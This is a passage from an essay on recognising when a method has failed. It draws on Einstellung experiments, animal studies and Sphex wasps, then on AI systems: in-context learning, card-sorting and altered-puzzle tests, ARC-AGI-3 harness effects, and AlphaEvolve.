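In a 1950 experiment that Shulman describes, Robert Harris put some volunteers under stress, for example by being abusive or by telling them that they had strong neurotic tendencies. The stressed volunteers took longer than the others to find the short method when it was the only one that worked, but they were no more likely to use the long method when both worked. This suggests that noticing a better method and abandoning a failed one are partly separate abilities.

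The way the problem is presented may matter too. Shulman reports that Luchins and his wife Edith had little success when they tried giving people real jars and water. *Einstellung defused* describes later experiments in which people who used real jars at a sink were less likely to persist with the long method than people who worked without them. A person's result on paper is therefore not a fixed measure of their flexibility.

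### Rats, baboons and people

Shulman found similar persistence in ten rats. The rats first learned to take a short path to food. He then used a harness to make each rat take a long zigzag path about 50 times. After he removed the harness, the short path was open again, but the rats took the long one far more often than they had before the harness training.

In *Baboons (Papio papio), but not humans, break cognitive set*, Pope, Meguerditchian and colleagues compared 15 baboons with 104 people on a computer task. As Pope explains in her dissertation, the participants first learned a three-step strategy and later could use a one-step shortcut instead. The baboons readily took the shortcut, while the people almost always kept using all three steps.

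In *Optional switch cognitive flexibility in primates*, Pope, Fagot and colleagues gave the same task to ten chimpanzees, which used the shortcut less than the baboons but more than the people. Individual chimpanzees differed greatly, and some changed strategy halfway through a trial. People performed worse when they changed strategy, an effect called a *switch cost*, but the chimpanzees did not. The researchers suggest that people may be more likely to persist with a strategy because of how they encode abstract rules.

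Capuchin and rhesus monkeys also used the shortcut at high rates soon after it became available, according to IFLScience's *Brainy monkeys outsmart humans in cognitive flexibility experiment*. The people had learned the original sequence faster than the monkeys, so they would score better on a test of how quickly participants learn a rule and worse on a test of how readily they drop it.

Some groups of people do better than others. Live Science's *Game Over* reports that Himba people in Namibia used the shortcut more often than American students, although 60 to 70 per cent of the Himba did not adopt it. Children between seven and ten were four times as likely as adults to use it, but more than half kept to the old strategy. The researchers think formal schooling may partly explain these differences, because it can encourage people to repeat a procedure and look for a single correct answer.

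These results do not show that baboons are better than people at recognising failure, because the three steps still worked when the shortcut was available, just as the long method still worked for the jars of 23, 49 and 3. A person might also have noticed the shortcut but assumed that the experimenter wanted the full sequence, which would be a false failure. A baboon is less likely to make that assumption.

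### The wasp that repeats itself

Writers on the mind often use a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* as their example of a creature that cannot change its method. The wasp paralyses a cricket as food for her young and drags it to the entrance of her burrow. She leaves it there, goes inside as if to check that all is well, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and goes inside again. In the popular version of the story, an experimenter did this 40 times, and she never pulled the cricket straight in. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for this kind of mechanical behaviour, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett used the story for 30 years.

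Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the experiment to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879. Fabre moved one wasp's cricket 40 times, but he also reported that in another colony of the same species, the wasps took the cricket straight in after two or three trials. The popular version comes from a 1963 book by Dean Wooldridge, an engineer. Wooldridge appears to have taken it from an earlier book, but he left out that book's description of an American wasp that stopped repeating itself.

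Later researchers also got mixed results. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tested one wasp on three days, and she broke the pattern after four to seven repetitions. The Dutch biologist Gerard Baerends tested a different species, which repeated the visit up to 20 times before breaking the pattern. Walter Teschner found a maximum of three or four repetitions in another species.

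The largest test was by Jane Brockmann, who published her results in 1985. She moved the prey of 31 wasps up to 15 times each:

| What the wasp did | Number of wasps |
|---|---|
| Repeated the visit all 15 times | 12 |
| Dragged the prey in without another visit | 10 |
| Gave up looking for the prey | 5 |
| Did not finish for other reasons | 4 |

The wasp may also have good reason to repeat the visit. Some wasps enter the burrow head first, turn round inside and come out facing the prey. Teschner noted that these wasps use the visit to turn round, so to skip it they have to learn to turn at the entrance. Brockmann thought that repositioning the prey and going in again was almost certainly an adaptation, because prey can easily get stuck when a wasp pulls it into the burrow. A wasp may therefore fail the test only because she is repeating a step she needs.

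One of Teschner's wasps had a similar problem that no experimenter had caused. Her burrow was on a steep slope, and six times she failed to grab her caterpillar quickly enough after turning round. The seventh time, she picked it up by the middle, carried it above the entrance, held it with her legs while she turned, and pulled it in. This looks like a new technique in response to repeated failure, but it is a single observation.

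Neither Keijzer nor the biologists he cites conclude that wasps are completely flexible. A wasp that breaks the pattern has not necessarily recognised anything, because a fixed rule that makes the visit less likely each time the prey moves would have the same effect. Habituation could similarly explain how slime moulds crossed the caffeine. But the wasp experiment does not support the usual contrast between rigid insects and flexible people. Ten out of 31 wasps changed what they did in the test that made wasps famous for rigidity, while eight out of 14 students failed to drop the long method after 40 practice problems.

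### How much recognition is enough?

These comparisons complicate the strict argument. Everyone would call the students intelligent, so the standard can't require a system to always recognise when a method has failed. But if succeeding once is enough, there is a good case that the wasp on the slope passes.

A defender can answer, as Ryle did, that intelligence is a disposition that people do not exercise on every occasion. The students could presumably have found 28 − 3 if someone had told them to start afresh. Some evidence suggests that failure made them more flexible. On the first two problems that allowed either method, 24 of the 81 students used the short method both times. After the problem that required it, at least 44 used it on two further problems.

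This answer is plausible, and it suggests a better measurement than pass or fail. Testers could count how many failures or hints a person or animal needs before changing method, and repeat the count after different amounts of practice and with different kinds of change. Recognition would then be a matter of degree, and a system could have more of it in one kind of problem than in another, as with a wasp that changes how she handles a cricket after four failures but might never learn to sort cards.

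The count would still need to account for prior knowledge. The short card-sorting program drops a rule after one failure, and nobody could reliably do better without a warning. It gets this score only because its programmer knew in advance what the tester would change.

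## Trained AI systems on unfamiliar problems

The programmer deserves the credit for the card-sorting program's score, but credit is harder to assign when a neural network does well on such a test, because nobody wrote its sorting rules. Whether "the AI" can notice a change depends on what the term refers to.

### Three systems that people call "the AI"

Suppose a company trains a network to filter spam. The *update rule* is the formula for adjusting the network's weights, usually a version of gradient descent. The *training loop* is that formula together with the example emails, the objective and the people who choose both. The *trained model* is the resulting network, which sorts emails with its weights fixed.

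When the spammers start putting their text inside pictures, the trained model still checks for suspicious words, finds none and lets the pictures through. Running the update rule again on the old emails would not help, because it would only make the network slightly better at catching the old spam. The training loop does adapt, because customers complain and an engineer collects examples of the new spam.

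On one view, gradient descent is the general intelligence, and the weights only record facts. A programmer who trains a network to recognise handwritten letters is using a general method, unlike one who writes the rules by hand. The finished weights contain details about the shapes of letters, but the same formula could have produced a translator if it had been given other data.

This view is weak in its use of the word "facts", because weights can also encode a procedure. If training produces a network that can learn new tasks by itself, the weights contain a general method, as the formula does. Supporters of the view can count the network as a second optimiser produced by the first, but then they have to give the network some of the credit.

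The opposite view is that no present training loop is generally intelligent, because a generally intelligent loop would learn to cope with any environment without help. When the data change a lot, somebody has to redefine the objective, and that person must already understand the new situation. This describes the spam filter well, but it is less obviously true of language models, because their basic training objective, to predict the next token, stays the same whatever the text is about. Somebody still has to find text of the new kind, however, and decide that the model should learn it.

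The result for the loop also depends on whether the engineers count as part of it, because the loop does not recognise the new spam without them. Either way, the result reveals little about the machine. Testing the trained model is more informative because nobody adjusts its weights during the test.

### Learning with frozen weights

A language model can learn a task from its *prompt*, the text that a user gives it. Suppose the prompt contains the pairs 3 → 7, 5 → 11 and 10 → 21, followed by 8. A model that answers 17 has inferred the rule, which is to double the number and add one, without any change to its weights. This is *in-context learning*, which became widely known in 2020 through OpenAI's model GPT-3. If the user deletes the examples and asks about 8 again, the model can no longer infer the rule.

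Buckman argues in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* that people compare the wrong things when they contrast machine learning with human learning. Training by gradient descent is slow, needs far more text than any person reads and can wipe out old skills. He compares it to evolution, which also improves by small local steps. He compares in-context learning, which is quick and needs only a few examples, to what a person learns in a lifetime.

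The comparison offers an answer to Kitchen's objection, in *A call for intrinsic learning*, that gradient descent keeps learning separate from cognition, whereas the two are inseparable in the brain. If Buckman is right, the objection applies only to training. When a running model works out the doubling rule, it learns the rule and produces the answer in the same calculation.

Buckman offers an analogy, not evidence, and he notes that it is imperfect. For example, a model at the start of a conversation can already do far more than a newborn baby. A more important difference for adapting to change is that people usually keep what they learn, while a model loses what it learned in context unless a program saves the text and gives it back to the model.

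A network with fixed weights can still learn, and a small example shows how. Suppose the task is to predict y from x with the formula y = wx, and the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4). Gradient descent can start at w = 0 and reduce half the sum of the squared errors. The slope there is −(1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = −10, so one step of size 0.2 moves w to 2, which fits both examples exactly. For a new x of 3, the prediction is 6.

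A language model contains *attention* layers, which compare the current item with earlier ones and combine information from those that match. In a simplified version, the layer multiplies the new x by each earlier x to get a measure of similarity, multiplies that by the matching y, and adds up the results. For x = 3, this gives

0.2 × (3 × 1 × 2 + 3 × 2 × 4) = 0.2 × 30 = 6

The answer is the same because the layer does the same multiplications in a different order. Its only weight, 0.2, never changes. If the examples are (1, 3) and (2, 6) instead, the layer predicts 9, which is also correct.

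Johannes von Oswald and colleagues described a general version of this construction in 2022. They also trained small networks with simplified attention on problems of this kind and found that the networks learned almost the same calculation. This is good evidence that gradient descent can produce a network that carries out something like gradient descent. It is weaker evidence about large language models, which have a more complicated form of attention and learn from ordinary text. In 2023, Lingfeng Shen and colleagues compared learning in context with gradient descent in a Llama model and found that they behaved differently. For instance, the order of the examples affected learning in context much more.

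The small layer also inherits a weakness of gradient descent. If the examples are (10, 20) and (20, 40), the right answer for x = 3 is still 6, but the layer predicts 600. The larger inputs make the landscape steeper, so a step size of 0.2 is far too large. The layer can adapt to a new w but not to the failure of an assumption in its learning method.

Researchers have also found signs of search inside trained networks. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the network in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, without its usual separate search procedure. From the network's internal activity, they could often identify the move it predicted it would make two turns later. When they interfered with the activity on that future move's square, the network became much worse at choosing its present move. In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues reported that a network trained to play Sokoban, a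 puzzle about pushing boxes, formed internal plans, and that they could change its behaviour by altering those plans.

These findings count against the view that weights record only facts. But a learned search method for chess can be as narrow as one a programmer wrote. Researchers have to change the problem to find out whether a trained model can detect when its method is no longer suitable.

### Changed rules and altered puzzles

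In 2025, Guangfu Hao and colleagues gave the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the researchers described the cards in words and had the models reason in writing before answering, the models matched or beat people at switching to the new rule. The results depended heavily on both conditions. As with the robot that had a black-and-white camera, a model that misreads a picture of a card may fail even if it would have dropped the old rule at once.

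The good results also need careful interpretation. Psychologists have written about this test for decades, so training data drawn from a large part of the internet almost certainly includes descriptions of it. Crooks and McNeil could exclude the 16 students who already knew about their water-jar test, but nobody can find a large language model trained without any text about card sorting. A high score shows that a model can drop a rule after negative feedback without any change to its weights, but not that it would detect a change in a task where it had no prior information that the rule might change.

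Other researchers altered familiar problems so that the usual solution gives a wrong answer. For example, 15 + 26 is 41 in ordinary arithmetic but 42 in base 9, where one carries at nine instead of ten. Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues (2023) told GPT-4 and other models about changes like this and found that they did much worse than on the standard versions, though they still got some of the altered problems right. In 2024, Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell tested people and GPT models on analogies between strings of letters. When they shuffled the alphabet, people still did well, but the models' performance fell sharply.

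Both groups announced the change, so a model that failed had trouble using the new rule rather than noticing it. A third set of problems comes closer to testing whether a model notices a change. Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. For example, if a baker sells 12 loaves and three are slightly burnt, the baker has still sold 12. Models often subtracted the irrelevant number, and one model's accuracy fell by as much as 65 percentage points. The problems gave no indication that the usual habit of using every number in the question had stopped working. This is a change of the third degree, like the electric car's hill.

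*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* cites all three studies as evidence that language models reason unreliably and depend heavily on memory. That was a fair reading of the models of 2023 and 2024, but the studies are weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026. Repeating the same tests would not settle the question, because developers can add problems with shuffled alphabets or irrelevant details about loaves to the training data. People can also fail such tests, like the eight students who could not find 28 − 3 after 40 practice problems. A better test would use problems that neither the model nor its developers had seen.

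### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, tried to build such a test. In March 2026 it released ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's coloured-grid puzzles (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

Each test item is a small computer game on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nothing on the screen changes until the player acts. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. In the official tests, a model's only instructions are that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win.

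The designers also tried to prevent players from relying on what they already know. The games contain no letters or numbers, and no conventions such as green for "go". The designers treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined. This is a practical way to test whether two problems belong to the same domain.

A new game is close to a change of the fourth degree, because a method that worked in the last game may be useless. It falls short of the fourth degree because the grid and the types of move stay the same and the player always has something to try. The changes within a game are smaller. The first level works as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned with new mechanics.

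The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each completed level it is roughly

(human actions / model's actions)²

with a cap that prevents one unusually quick solution from distorting the result. If people need 10 actions and the model needs 20, the model gets 25 per cent for that level. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last is worth a third.

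At the release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50 per cent. A model would also score about 0.5 per cent if it completed only the first level of every five-level game and used 3.7 times as many actions as people. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in one set-up and 99.9 per cent in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Newer models have appeared since, including GPT-6.2 Astra, which is listed in IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking from late November. That ranking is based on users' votes in blind comparisons, which don't measure how well a model copes with an unfamiliar game.

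The foundation says humans can solve 100 per cent of the games because it required at least two of the ten people who tried each game to complete every level. The figure does not describe how a typical player performs. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games, which are easier than the private ones used for the official results. OpenAI has an interest in making the human score look modest, but it based the estimate on the foundation's own records of play.

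In its better set-up, at the highest reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96 per cent of levels. Before the release, ARC Prize had wrongly expected that even a model that could finish the games would need to explore much more than a person. The result is important by Chollet's measure of intelligence, which is the efficiency of learning, although the benchmark counts only actions in the game, not thinking. The run in which Astra scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

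### What the harness contributes

The two set-ups use the same model weights but differ in their *harness*, the software that passes information between the game and the model. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses the record when it becomes too long.

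A model that learns in context can use only what is still in its context. When OpenAI investigated why an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done badly, it found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record instead of cutting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

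Astra's results show the same effect on the private games:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points. In the left-hand column, a little reasoning unexpectedly gave a worse score than none. This may be because a model without private reasoning does its thinking in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. If so, a model that reasons a little in private loses thoughts that would have helped it on the next turn.

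Some harnesses add much more than memory. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying three of the public games. On a variant of another game, it raised the score of Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.0 to 97.1 per cent, but on a different game the model scored 0.0 per cent with or without it. The harness's designers had supplied a strategy that suited some games and not others. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes a harness with as much human knowledge built in as possible, which scored 95.3 per cent on the public games.

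Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports warnings that Astra's record scores rely on "heavy prompt optimization rather than true general intelligence". That criticism would apply to a harness that contained strategies for particular games. It applies less well to the Provider Adapter, because keeping a record of earlier reasoning does not tell a model how any game works. A person who forgot their plans after each move would also do badly, but we would not conclude that they were unable to reason.

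ARC Prize still prefers the Standard harness for comparing models from different companies, and thinks a future general AI should be able to succeed with it. There is good reason to have a common standard. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) counts even a changed description of ARC-AGI-3, or the removal of its pictures, as a different environment, and keeps all such details fixed when comparing agents. Many news reports, however, compared scores from different harnesses, setting Astra's 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent with the Standard harness.

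Under the strict argument, a system needs memory because it can't recognise that a method keeps failing if it has no record of having tried it. The Standard harness therefore tests both working out the game and choosing what to write down, while the Provider Adapter mostly tests the first. The Provider Adapter's higher score is better evidence of what the model can learn, as long as we credit that score to the model with its memory and not to the weights alone.

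### Can mass trial solve these puzzles?

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5 per cent on the first version of ARC, at an estimated cost of $346,000 for 100 puzzles. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, by Rolf Pfister and Hansueli Jud, argues that o3 succeeded by trying enormous numbers of combinations of known operations, and that this is not intelligence.

They identify two features of the puzzles that make this possible. First, every solution combines a few basic operations, such as reflecting a grid or changing a colour. The solver never has to decide how to represent the problem, which is often the hard part. Second, each puzzle comes with worked examples, so the solver can test a rule on them before submitting an answer. If there were 50 operations and the right rule was a sequence of four, a program could test all 6.25 million (50⁴) sequences and submit only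 one that fitted the examples.

Many real problems do not allow extensive trial and error. Pressing the wrong buttons on a coffee machine spoils the drink, and a driver can't try a million ways of taking a bend. A robot could rehearse in a simulation, but Pfister and Jud reply that somebody must already understand a situation well enough to simulate it. They would call what the robot learns this way a skill.

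*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, describes the best systems in the 2025 ARC competition similarly, but concludes that "refinement is intelligence". These systems propose solutions, check them and try again until the result stops changing. People who define intelligence as efficient search can agree with the survey, provided that the checking makes the search much more efficient. A version of o3 that used much less computation still scored 75.7 per cent, for about $20 a puzzle instead of $3,460, so Pfister and Jud's point about cost applies mainly to the last 12 points of o3's score.

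The objection applied to the preview of ARC-AGI-3 in 2025. Its organisers ranked entries mainly by levels completed, and *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that an entry could take up to 96,000 steps per game. The winner, StochasticGoose, learned to predict which actions would change the screen, and scored 12.58 per cent. The runner-up, Blind Squirrel, mapped the screens it had seen and the moves between them, much as breadth-first search maps squares on a grid. Both explored as many actions as they could.

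The full version makes this strategy almost worthless. On a level where people need 50 actions, the official test stops a model after about 250, and a model that finishes only at that point scores 4 per cent. Breadth-first search on a map can examine another square without moving there, but a player in these games has to use actions to reach it. The designers also required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, with some allowance for the easy first levels.

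A model could still make a large number of trials that the benchmark doesn't count. Once it has learned how a game works, it can try out long sequences of moves in its own simulation. ARC Prize saw Astra do this when Astra also had a sandbox for running code. In tu93, a maze with guards and patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find its way through. It then added rules for combat, wrote another program to model the patrols, and used a further program to compare its predictions with what appeared on the screen.

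Pfister and Jud's objection does not apply to this case in its original form. Astra may well have searched through many sequences of moves, but it first had to represent the game, and nobody had supplied the simulation. Of the ARC-AGI-3 results, this one also comes closest to what the strict argument requires, because Astra had written a program to look for gaps between prediction and observation, which are a sign that the current model of the game is wrong. However, ARC Prize presents tu93 as an example and does not report how often Astra abandoned a mistaken idea, or how long this took. Because Astra used a sandbox, the case also tests the model and its tools together.

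The objection still partly holds. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world, and it does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. Some games also let the player undo a move, which is not possible with a coffee machine. Pfister and Jud would prefer a test in about ten unrelated simulated worlds, with no system entering the same world twice. In one, the system might have to build a shelter on Mars with a robot's body, and in another, produce a chemical element on a gas planet in a universe with four dimensions.

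A further difficulty is that companies could train a model on a very large number of similar games. The foundation suspects that something like this happened with the two earlier versions of ARC. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the correct mapping between numbers and colours, although the prompt had not mentioned that mapping. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation made only 25 games public, kept 110 hidden, and deliberately made the hidden ones different. This protects the answers, but companies can still train models on the general format.

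Later levels of the games mostly build on earlier ones, so a player can often extend a method instead of dropping it. A sharper test of recognition would include a level that looked like the previous ones but made the old method fail, as the jars of 28, 76 and 3 units did. Testers could then count the actions a model wasted before it changed its approach.

### A search for better searches

Astra's maze program was a search method that the model wrote for a single game. Other systems improve search methods over a longer period. One of the best known is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. It combines language models with a form of artificial selection:

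1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that runs any version of the program and scores it.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some earlier versions from a database and puts them in a prompt, with their scores.
3. Language models suggest changes to the code.
4. The evaluator runs the new version. If it does well, it goes into the database, and the process repeats.

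In one project, AlphaEvolve started with an optimiser that used a relative of gradient descent to look for ways of multiplying two grids of numbers with as few multiplications as possible. The ordinary method needs 64 multiplications for four-by-four grids. Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs seven for two-by-two grids, and applying it twice handles four-by-four grids with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve rewrote parts of the optimiser, including how it chose its starting points and what it added to its objective to guide the search. The improved optimiser found a method for four-by-four grids that needs 48 multiplications and also works for complex numbers.

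This is a change of method by any ordinary standard, and no person chose it. AlphaEvolve also found a faster way to do one of the calculations used to train Google's Gemini models, which cut their training time by about 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini models, so it slightly improved the process that produces its own components.

People still chose the problem, wrote the evaluator and decided which code could change. The language models' weights and the cycle of proposing, testing and selecting stayed the same during the search, so this system too has a fixed rule at the top. AlphaEvolve depends most on the evaluator, which, like the monitor that counted complaints about the baker's bread, can't detect that the score has become misleading.

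Astra had less help with its objective in ARC-AGI-3, because it had to work out what winning meant in each game. But as OpenAI explains, the harness also shows a model which level it has reached. An increase in that number confirms that the model's idea of winning was right, whereas a fall in complaints gives the baker no such confirmation.
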